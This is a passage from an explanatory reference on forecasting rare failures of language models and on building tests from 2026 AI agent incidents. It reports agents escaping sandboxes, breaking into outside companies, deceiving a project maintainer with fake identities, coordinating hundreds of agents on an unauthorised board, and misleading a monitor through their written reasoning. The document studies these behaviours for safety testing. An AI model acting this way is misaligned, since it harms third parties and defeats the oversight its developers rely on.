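Suppose the worst query in 100 scores −1.5 and the worst in 1,000 scores −1.0. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the worst score.

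| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 55% |

No query in the test worked more than 7% of the time, but the forecast for a million queries includes one that works more than half the time. Small differences in the test change this forecast a good deal. If the worst query in 1,000 had worked 5.0% of the time, the forecast for the worst query in a million would be 40%, and at 8.5% it would be 67%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which queries are in the test.

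The theorem does not determine which of the three families a model's scores belong to. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink regularly as developers use more computation. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar pattern. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but the main evidence for the line is the accuracy of its forecasts.

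### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also extrapolated from a bell curve fitted to all the test scores.

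In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. The table gives average forecast errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

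| What they forecast | Error of the tail line | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worst query produces a dangerous answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set risk of producing a dangerous keyword | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer in the whole deployment, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

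The tail line was more accurate in every row, especially when forecasting how common risky queries would be. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that an error of that size would make no practical difference. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Projections from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten more often, in 86% of cases.

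Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Forecasts from the tail line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for those from the bell curve.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, though a model can give the same dangerous information in many different wordings. In a more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a keyword. One question that matters for release is whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and the forecast was right about this in 75% of cases.

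The multiple-choice experiment has a similar weakness, because a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work. The method's advantage also narrowed in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had produced a misaligned choice. In those cases, its forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 14 percentage points on average, while the bell curve's forecast was off by 18.

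No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method could fail. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above it don't reveal the drop.

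### A rare kind of prompt that the test misses

The forecast in the worked example assumes that the million deployment queries resemble the 1,000 test queries. Suppose instead that one query in 100,000 belongs to a rare kind that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A million deployment queries would contain about ten of these, but a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of containing one, so the test results and the line would almost certainly stay the same.

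The worst query in a million would then succeed 90% of the time instead of the forecast 55%. The error is much larger in the forecast of how common such queries are. A 90% chance corresponds to a score of 2.25, which the line reaches at about 3 billion queries, so the forecast is one such query in about 3 billion. The true figure is one in 100,000, about 30,000 times higher.

Rivers that flood for different reasons present the same problem. A gauge may have recorded 40 years of spring snowmelt floods but no hurricane floods, and extrapolating from the snowmelt floods could badly underestimate the size of a hurricane flood. Hydrologists can analyse the two kinds separately, but only if they know that hurricanes reach the basin.

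According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the forecast assumes that the scores keep following a straight line up to the size of the deployment, and that the test includes the kinds of input that will score highest there. They checked the forecast on real prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

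In one example, where the failure was an offensive first word, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this example because its error was large, but the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test. An offensive first word is also much milder than help with a weapon, so forecasts for the most severe risks may not be wrong by the same amount.

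They also separate the forecast's error into three parts.

| Source of error | What causes it | Usual effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The top test scores are rarer or more common than their plotting positions imply | Too high, when fitting ten scores |
| Curvature | The scores bend away from a straight line | Too high or too low |
| Occupancy | The test lacks a rare, risky kind of input that deployment contains | Too low |

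The rank error may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Hydrologists have proposed other plotting positions to reduce this bias. Schwarzer and Niekum show that some positions remove it on average, but chance still affects any single test. Since this error tends to raise forecasts made from a few top scores, the eleven forecasts that were too low probably reflect curvature or kinds of prompt missing from the test.

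If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can predict how the model will respond to the rare ones. A better formula would therefore not solve the occupancy problem.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried changing the model to make the forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, used the test to forecast the deployment's highest scores, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error.

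In their main language-model experiment, a model had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Their training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 (roughly 8 for the error itself), compared with less than 6 for either ordinary safety training or a statistical correction to the forecast.

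The results were less striking elsewhere. In a navigation game with rare layouts full of traps, the method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as training the agent to play better did. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version that barely changed the model's behaviour reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

A model can be dangerous even if its forecast is accurate. When the researchers trained the password model without blocking training signals that would raise a risk score, the forecast improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They then blocked those signals and checked that the model had not learned to leak the password later in its reply, where the risk score would miss it. In 8,064 sampled replies from a larger model, the original version leaked the password 388 times and the trained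 version never did.

Training a model this way requires examples of the rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and layouts, but only with the kinds of attack and trap that appeared in training. They also did not test the training on any language model above 8 billion parameters. Their method could make a known but rare kind of failure easier to forecast from small tests, but it gives no reason to expect the forecast to hold for a kind of attack absent from training.

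### Making rare failures common on purpose

Testers can also produce the rare failure deliberately and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, they draw examples from an altered source in which the failure is common, and weight each example by its probability under the original source divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, and an altered copy gives the same answer half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy then gets a weight of 1/5,000, the ratio of the original's rate to the copy's. Multiplying the copy's rate of ½ by this weight recovers the original rate of 1 in 10,000. There is about a 95% chance that 500 replies from the original would include no harmful answers, while 500 from the copy would include about 250.

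Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built such copies by activation steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then added that difference to the model's activity as it generated replies. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

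Trying each request only once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In one study, five models with safety training received 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 random tries per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

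Ordinary rewording also changed the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the paraphrases better at drawing out harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective paraphrase. The lower figure is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but the rise is still very large. A team that tests only the exact words from a recorded incident could therefore find almost no risk and miss a serious risk in a similar phrasing.

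The researchers also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among held-out queries. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so most of the deployment queries were apparently new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. The deployment set was also little more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

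This kind of importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. If the original model can cause harm in a way that its steered copy rarely does, a limited sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues tested single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering, which is far simpler than an agent's work over several hours.

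### When no example can be found

Prompts can also be drawn from an altered source. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random prompt would make a very small language model choose one particular next token (a word or part of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to learn the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling, which searched for prompts that favoured the token, gave the best estimates.

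Such a search fails if it can't find any prompt that works. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a program that scrambles its input using SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. We can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the function as random, even though we can't feasibly find an input that produces it. A model that misbehaves only after a signal no tester can guess would pose a similar problem for a search.

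"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" also tests a way to estimate how often a model produces a rare token without needing an example of that failure. The method splits the model's internal activity on each sample into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial activity patterns, some of which may produce the rare token. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling, and its estimates depend on the two parts being close to independent.

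*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from physics to study very rare outputs. The researchers used a small model trained on children's stories and defined the rare event as text that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and kept or rejected it using a rule that favoured difficult text. They then corrected for this bias, as in importance sampling. According to the conference's lay summary of the paper, 8 million generations were enough to study texts with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. That probability is too small to check by ordinary sampling, and the researchers claim only that their estimates for the rarest texts are likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

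*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts multilevel splitting, which divides a very rare event into a series of less rare stages. At each stage, testers keep the examples closest to the failure and create variations of them. If one in ten examples passes at each of nine stages, the failure has a probability of one in a billion, although each stage may need only a few thousand examples. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so the method varies the model's internal activity instead. However, some of the resulting states may not correspond to any prompt a user could write.

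Deliberately producing failures can itself be dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum give this as a reason to extrapolate from milder results, at least for severe failures. Testers can delete a chatbot's harmful answer, but an agent may fail by taking a harmful action, as in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which began inside a test.

### Why extrapolation doesn't find new kinds of failure

All of these methods begin with a failure that somebody has already defined. The rarest estimates also come from the simplest settings.

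| Work | Failure defined in advance | Rarity or scale reached |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A dangerous sentence or keyword, or a misaligned multiple-choice answer | Deployments of up to 500,000 queries |
| Angell and colleagues | An answer that a judge model scores as harmful | About 1 in 10,000, checked by ordinary sampling |
| Wu and Hilton | One particular next token | 1 in a billion, checked by ordinary sampling |
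| Dorman and colleagues | Text that is unusually hard to read or unusually probable or improbable | 1 in a hundred trillion, unchecked |

A team that extrapolates how often an agent reveals a password to a billion queries learns nothing about whether the agent would attack a package proxy, because that is a different failure and needs its own score. Agents are also hard to score. The 1.5% of runs in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox is an elicitation probability for one scenario, and a team would need similar figures for hundreds of scenarios to extrapolate. Running each of 1,000 scenarios 100 times would take 100,000 runs, and a scenario with a true rate of 0.5% would still have a 61% chance of showing no attempts in its 100 runs.

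The team could use near misses to get a finer score, for example by counting how many steps towards an escape the agent completed. But someone would have to choose the steps, and an agent that escaped by another route might score zero until it succeeded. Dorman and colleagues face a similar difficulty with failures that are either present or absent, and recommend a smoother measure that rises as the failure gets closer.

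A search can still find unexpected kinds of failure if they affect the chosen measure. Dorman and colleagues searched for text that was hard to read and expected it to be improbable too. Some of the most extreme examples instead repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned them quite high probability. The researchers found this mechanism because it raised the readability score they were tracking, so they would have missed a failure that left the score unchanged.

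Some work in other fields claims to generate unprecedented extremes. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, start from data with no extreme events. They prove that if a model fits the ordinary cases much better than the missing extremes, its predicted distribution must differ from the true one by at least a certain amount.

They remedy this by supplying the missing information from outside the training data. During training, they make the model's outputs match a known or assumed distribution for some quantity, such as the heaviest rainfall on a map. The model can then produce storms larger than any in its data. The distribution may come from physical theory, other data or a guess, and the results depend on whether it is right. These storms are unprecedented in size, but the researchers chose rainfall beforehand as the quantity that matters. An AI tester could do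 the same with the severity of a known failure, though no theory of AI failures is comparable to the physics of rain.

Unlike extrapolation, the incident record can provide evidence that a particular kind of failure exists. Suppose an incident reveals the rare kind of prompt from the earlier example. A team could then test that kind directly instead of relying on a long extrapolation. If it wrote 100 such prompts, it would see about 90 failures. If the developer's logs showed that such prompts make up one query in 100,000, the team could multiply that share by 0.9 and expect about nine failures per million queries. Without the incident, the original forecast would leave out those nine failures, and the team could not tell from the 1,000 test results that they were missing.

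## How are past incidents turned into tests, and would such tests have caught the agent incidents of 2026?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents from four developers attacked outsiders' computer systems, mostly during tests of how well the agents could hack. Most of the dates below come from the Associated Press timeline.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's systems | January | 9 September |
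| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 16–21 July |
| Three other Claude models attacked real organisations | By late July | 30 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark altered a real website's database | July | 5 August |
| Agents targeted real people and organisations in a UK government test | 25–28 July | August |

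Many of these tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve secret information. Anthropic found that one outside company had built the exercises in all four of its incidents, and that a configuration error had left internet access open. The start-up Irregular ran the tests at Google and Meta, and its spokesperson linked Meta's incident to the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Some of these incidents may therefore share a cause.

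The UK test produced the clearest case of an agent deceiving people. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who had to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent ran on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

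OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. It missed the January incident at first, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. At a rate of 1 in 23,500, a team repeating a similar mix of exercises would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such an attack. A test that recreates the conditions behind an incident should need far fewer runs.

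### From an incident to a test

The procedure below is this reference's own adaptation of the standard project flood, not an established AI standard. It has five steps:

1. Reconstruct the conditions behind each incident.
2. Remove details that made no difference.
3. Transpose the remaining conditions to the system under test.
4. Combine conditions that different incidents recorded separately.
5. Exclude some combinations by a rule written down in advance.

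For example, a team testing an office agent that reads and sends a company's email might start with the near miss that OpenAI disclosed in November, in which an agent, after a context reset, wrote scripts to copy outgoing email but never ran them.

To reconstruct the incident, the team can use the framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which is based on accident analysis in industries such as aviation and sorts causes into three groups. System factors are present wherever the agent runs, and include its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague task, excessive access or misleading information. Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They are the most direct causes of the incident, but they arise from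 the other two groups.

Factors from different groups combined in one of Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials exposed by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. The system factors included recklessness, a tendency to interpret evidence in favour of continuing, and the absence of the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single cause. The contextual factors included a prompt that wrongly stated there was no internet access and did not list the systems the model could attack. The main cognitive error was treating signs of the real internet as part of a simulation.

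Ezell and colleagues present the framework as a source of hypotheses to check, and the hypothesis a team accepts can affect the test it builds. Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, describes the Hugging Face breach as a theft of benchmark answers. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, concluded in August 2026 that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. A team that accepted the theft explanation would put an answer key within the agent's reach, while a team that accepted METR's explanation would make the scoring hard to understand.

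For the email near miss, the team would list the context reset as a system factor, because the agent's software performs it, and mailbox access as a contextual factor. The team would also record what it doesn't know, such as why the agent never ran the scripts.

#### Finding out which details matter

Anthropic's study of another incident shows how a team can use experiments to remove accidental details. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into a fictional company, found a real one with almost the same name and attacked that instead. Anthropic ended the transcript shortly before the attack, changed one detail at a time and had the model continue from there repeatedly.

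| Change to the transcript | Replays with any action against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, while extra evidence that the company was real made almost none. A test for this failure should therefore leave it unclear whether the agent has permission to attack, and it can use a company in any line of business. It is probably worth keeping the two company names similar, since that helped the model mistake one company for the other.

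A detail that doesn't matter to one model may matter to another. In a third incident, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, and in none when Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one. A team that considered the name incidental and left it out of a test would have removed the one cue that sometimes stopped this model.

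For the office agent, the team might remove the email program's brand and the address the scripts would have sent the messages to. It would keep the context reset and the live mailbox until it found a reason in the replays to drop them.

#### Moving and combining the conditions

The team can adapt the near miss to its own office agent if that agent also has a live mailbox and a context that resets during long tasks. If the agent can only draft messages for a person to send, the original failure can't happen in the same way, and the team would need a different version of the test, or no test.

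Anthropic has some evidence that reckless behaviour carries over from hacking exercises to other kinds of work. It built tests around software engineering, data engineering and server maintenance, in which an agent could finish the task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 never tried, and Anthropic thinks the behaviours seen in the incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The team should therefore test its agent on realistic office work rather than on a hacking exercise that includes email.

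The flood engineers also combined conditions, within limits, when they assumed that the storm of March 1913 followed the wet winter of 1932–33. The team can add conditions from Anthropic's incidents to the email near miss in the same way.

A test based on the January incident would give the agent an impossible task and no way to give up. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into somebody else's system. Anthropic later tested whether having an exit matters, using the internal research model, which had also lost its target. When given a command for ending an impossible task, that model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering the loss.

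Tests based on the Mythos 5 package incident could include an instruction whose effect weakens as the model keeps working. In replays of the incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder stopped the behaviour in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

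Together these conditions make a new scenario. The office agent has to send a client a file by the end of the day, but its permission to open the folder has expired. It has no command for reporting that the task is impossible, and a context reset has removed the instruction not to send company mail through outside accounts. The test measures whether the agent stops, asks for help or finds a way round the restriction. No single incident contains all of these conditions, but each condition is based on recorded incidents.

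#### Choosing what to leave out

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent produce 1,023 scenarios with at least one present. If the team allows no more than three unusual conditions at once, 175 remain. The limit of three is arbitrary, as was the Corps' choice of winter, but writing it down before testing prevents the team from dropping a scenario because the agent seems likely to fail it.

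The rule could also require that every condition have a dated source and that all of them can occur in the same session. The email scenario passes. Its three unusual conditions are an impossible task, no exit and a lost instruction. If the team also switched off the company's email monitoring, that would add a fourth unusual condition, and the rule would exclude that version.

Under the rule, the team should count conditions with a common cause as one. If four conditions each occur independently in 1% of sessions, all four coincide in one session in 100 million. But if one expired login both blocks the folder and disables the monitoring, those two conditions will always occur together. In AISI's tests, open internet access and disabled safeguards coincided in every run because the institute had chosen both.

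The team would choose the remaining scenarios with the worst plausible outcomes, much as the Corps chose the most suitable severe storm from its shortlist. The team would keep the list of excluded scenarios and reconsider them as new incidents appeared. In New Orleans, by contrast, the Corps kept its original standard hurricane even after the National Weather Service revised it.

### Replaying an incident from the middle

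AISI and Anthropic both published replays of the GitHub incident on 23 October 2026. Anthropic's version resumed the task from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Replays can also test possible remedies. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this tendency to continue "momentum", because the model's own progress notes led it to treat the plan as sound.

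AISI started its replays from a standard summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers then either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. The model often acknowledged the harm but attacked anyway. When researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

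This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an early warning greatly reduced attacks. The teams edited different text and may have started at different points. AISI's summary may already have committed the model to a plan, which would make AISI's result similar to those from Anthropic's replays that started after the attack had begun. For the office agent, the team should place the same warning at several points in the task, because a safeguard that works at the start may fail an hour later.

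A replay measures how likely an agent is to attack once it has reached a particular point, but not how often it gets there. In a hypothetical example, one model reaches that point in 1 run out of 1,000 and then attacks 83% of the time, or about 0.8 attacks per 1,000 runs. Another reaches it in 1 run out of 100 and attacks 13% of the time, or 1.3 attacks per 1,000 runs. The second model looks much safer in replay but carries out more attacks overall.

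Comparisons between models have a further problem, because each model has to continue from steps that another model took, and a more cautious model might never have taken them. Which model looks safer can also depend on the transcript. In Anthropic's September replays, Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step every time it continued the Mythos 5 package transcript, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time. When they continued the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time.

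Replay is therefore best for finding out why an incident happened and whether a particular change would have stopped it. To estimate how often a new agent would repeat the incident, a team has to start from the beginning.

### Rebuilding the conditions from the start

Anthropic also recreated the incidents as complete simulated tasks. In its capture-the-flag version, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on a realistic but simulated internet. An AI tester ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

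Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. October's 83% is a different measure, of how often Mythos 5 began one specific attack from one point in a transcript. At an 82% failure rate, two runs would have about a 97% chance of exposing the behaviour. At the lower rate of 9 in 43, which AISI recorded without trying to provoke an attack, ten runs would have about a 90% chance.

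The absolute rates may not carry over to real use. Anthropic doesn't know how often deployed agents are given impossible tasks or unclear permissions, and its automated tester adapted the scenario to elicit misbehaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but took the people for bots or actors.

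A model that reasons this way in a simulation is correct, so testers can't be sure that it would behave as badly if the people were real. They can make the test more convincing, but connecting it to real systems would recreate the danger they are trying to study. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. For the office agent, a closed email system with invented clients is safer, although the messages would have to be convincing enough for a careful agent to treat them as real.

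By contrast, when Anthropic tested eight production Claude models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of them attacked the simulated Hugging Face. The test gave the agent a task with no honest solution, security flaws that were deliberately easy to exploit, and notes left by other agents explaining how to proceed. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

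OpenAI's agents may have been more likely to attack because they had learned a tendency to cheat in training, or the simplified version may have left out something important. The lack of attacks by Claude models shows that a failure recorded at one developer may not appear when another developer recreates the incident as a test for its own models. Anthropic did not report testing any of OpenAI's agents, so the test might still have caught the problem in them.

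AISI's tests suggest that some of these failures occur in models from more than one company. The Indian Express reports that AISI found similar unauthorised behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other models in various simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The tests covered only cybersecurity, so they don't show whether the same reasoning would appear in an office task.

A rebuilt test can also fail because the harmful behaviour goes unnoticed. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 package transcript. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor, another AI model, to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The team testing the office agent should therefore score what the agent did with the mail separately from its explanation.

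### What a team could have known at the end of May

These tests came after the incidents. To judge whether a team could have designed them beforehand, suppose it could use only information public by 31 May 2026.

That record already contained some of the conditions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, described an earlier internal version that had escaped its sandbox and posted about the escape online. It also described reckless searches for users' credentials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* noted that in about 29% of transcripts, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Ezell and colleagues had cited an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests.

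| Later event | Conditions with a public precedent | Conditions with no clear public precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the Medicare portal | An agent going beyond its task | Unauthorised entry to a live government service |
| Hugging Face breach | Escape from a sandbox; cheating on an evaluation | A break-in at an outside company; hundreds of agents acting together |
| Breaches in Anthropic's evaluations | Reckless pursuit of a task; suspicion that the surroundings are a test | Attacks on real organisations that the model took for part of the exercise |
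| AISI's incident | Open internet access; safeguards switched off; reckless pursuit of a task | Unprompted deception of a real person; agents leaving accounts for later agents to use |

The strongest case for tests based on the record comes from Anthropic's evaluations. A team could have built a test that combined a reckless agent, a task with no permitted solution and surroundings that might or might not be real. Anthropic says the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but not a new kind of misalignment. Its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no in-scope solution.

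The failure was therefore reasonably expected by the definition used here, but a developer with far more information than the public did not test for it. One possible reason is that earlier results were encouraging, which could easily have led a team to spend its testing budget elsewhere. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the April system card, reports that the failure rate on a test of destructive actions in live systems had fallen from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

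The Medicare case is harder to judge. A team could have turned the earlier sandbox escape into a test of whether an agent would enter an outside website without permission. OpenAI said only that its models "took actions we did not intend", and the Australian government said the portal held aggregate health statistics and that no personal information had been accessed. Without knowing what task the agent had, a tester can't tell whether that test would have reproduced the conditions of the incident.

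For the Hugging Face breach, the record could have justified testing whether one agent would leave its sandbox to gain an advantage in an evaluation. It gave much less reason to test a large group of agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Thubron reports that the breach lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services.

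When agents can communicate, a rare discovery by one can spread to many. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. A test that runs a single agent 100 times has a 90% chance of finding nothing. Among 1,200 agents, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finds the way out, and if it can tell the others, hundreds may follow. A team would have to run many agents together to detect this, and in May it had little reason, based on the public record, to run such a test.

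AISI's incident involved two conditions that the earlier record did not clearly support. The institute said it had never observed agents targeting real people with social engineering, and Anthropic had not seen dishonesty of that severity in its internal evaluations. A test built from the frozen record might still have exposed the deception by accident, because it would have given the agent an impossible task and room to improvise, but only if the simulated world included people to deceive.

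### Earlier events and later disclosures

A team with access to companies' private records would have had more evidence. The early signs of the Hugging Face breach appeared inside OpenAI before the end of May, and Gemini's break-ins happened that month. Knowing of either case, a team could have treated an attack on an outside company as a recorded failure, or very close to one.

Developers can have records of incidents they haven't noticed. Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident throughout the spring but did not identify the attack until August. After its own incident, AISI reviewed about 40,000 older evaluation transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Developers that search their existing logs before designing new tests may find that some failures they considered unprecedented have already happened.

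Testing practice takes time to change, even after an incident becomes public. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and AISI began its runs with open internet access on 25 July. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and later admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. Four days was little time to redesign an evaluation, but the breach was reason enough to check how the agents might use that access.

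### The risk of hindsight

Once an incident is known, its causes look more obvious. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had access to the open internet and their safeguards were disabled. AISI, which had designed the exercise, said it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what happened. Willison wrote this after AISI had published its findings and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar cases. He may be right about the set-up, but his judgement doesn't show what a tester would have predicted in May.

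The retrospective check above has the same weakness. Once the details of an event are known, it is easy to search the earlier record and find a precedent. Broad descriptions, such as "an agent going beyond its task", make this even easier.

A fairer check would use incidents that haven't happened yet. A team could freeze the record today, write its list of tests and have an outside body keep a dated copy. After a year, reviewers would compare the list with what happened, counting both the incidents it missed and the tests that matched nothing. They would also need to consider the list's length, because a longer list matches more incidents by chance. If a team chose 12 of the 175 scenarios at random, it would have about a 7% chance of including any particular one, so several matches would be impressive. A team that listed all 175 would match every incident that fits one of them without showing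 any skill in choosing.

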